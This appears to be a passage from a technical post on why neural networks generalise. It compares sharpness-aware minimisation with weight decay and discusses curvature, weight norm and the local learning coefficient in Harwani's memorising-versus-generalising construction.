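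| Training | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 20 |
| SAM only | 0 of 180 |
| Weight decay, with or without SAM | 99% of 200 |

The networks trained with SAM alone were the flattest. For the one-layer network at modulus 113, the largest curvature averaged 0.0007 with the weakest SAM setting and 0.055 with weight decay, so the networks that generalised were about 80 times as sharp. In these runs, SAM helped only when weight decay was also present, whereas Scherlis and Belrose had suggested that SAM improves generalisation by finding flat basins. Adding SAM to weight decay made networks generalise in as little as a quarter of the epochs, though each SAM step takes about twice the computation.

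This is strong evidence that low curvature alone doesn't make a network generalise. It is weaker evidence against volume, partly because cross-entropy flattens out as a network becomes more confident. Raising the correct logit's lead over the others from 10 to 15 on every example cuts the curvature with respect to the logits about 150-fold without changing any answer. Some of the flatness in the networks without weight decay could therefore come from larger logits.

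Harwani also proves that flatness can fail to distinguish a memorising network from a generalising one, but the example supports the volume explanation. The task is to multiply the first two of d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The memorising network has one neuron for each training example, and the generalising network has one for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs. The table covers the case with ten inputs, 100 training examples and a scale factor of 1 in Harwani's construction.

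| | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 12 | 12 |
| Squared norm | 9,200 | 16 |
| Local learning coefficient | 50 | 18 |

Harwani derives the curvature and the norm. The coefficients λ follow from counting constraints, provided any spare neurons stay inactive. The memorising network must satisfy a separate condition for each of its 100 examples, which gives λ = 50. In the generalising network, each neuron computes a constant plus a weighted sum of the other eight inputs, so the data fix nine numbers per neuron. That makes 36 in total, which gives λ = 18. The two networks have the same total curvature because the generalising network concentrates it in fewer directions.

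In this example, norm and degeneracy both favour the generalising network, but total curvature does not. Harwani measured curvature, not λ or local volume, so the experiments don't show whether the SAM-trained networks were more degenerate or only less steep. It would help to distinguish the two explanations if λ were measured in networks that generalise while their norm rises, such as Singh and colleagues', or in Truong and colleagues' clamped networks, whose norm can't change.
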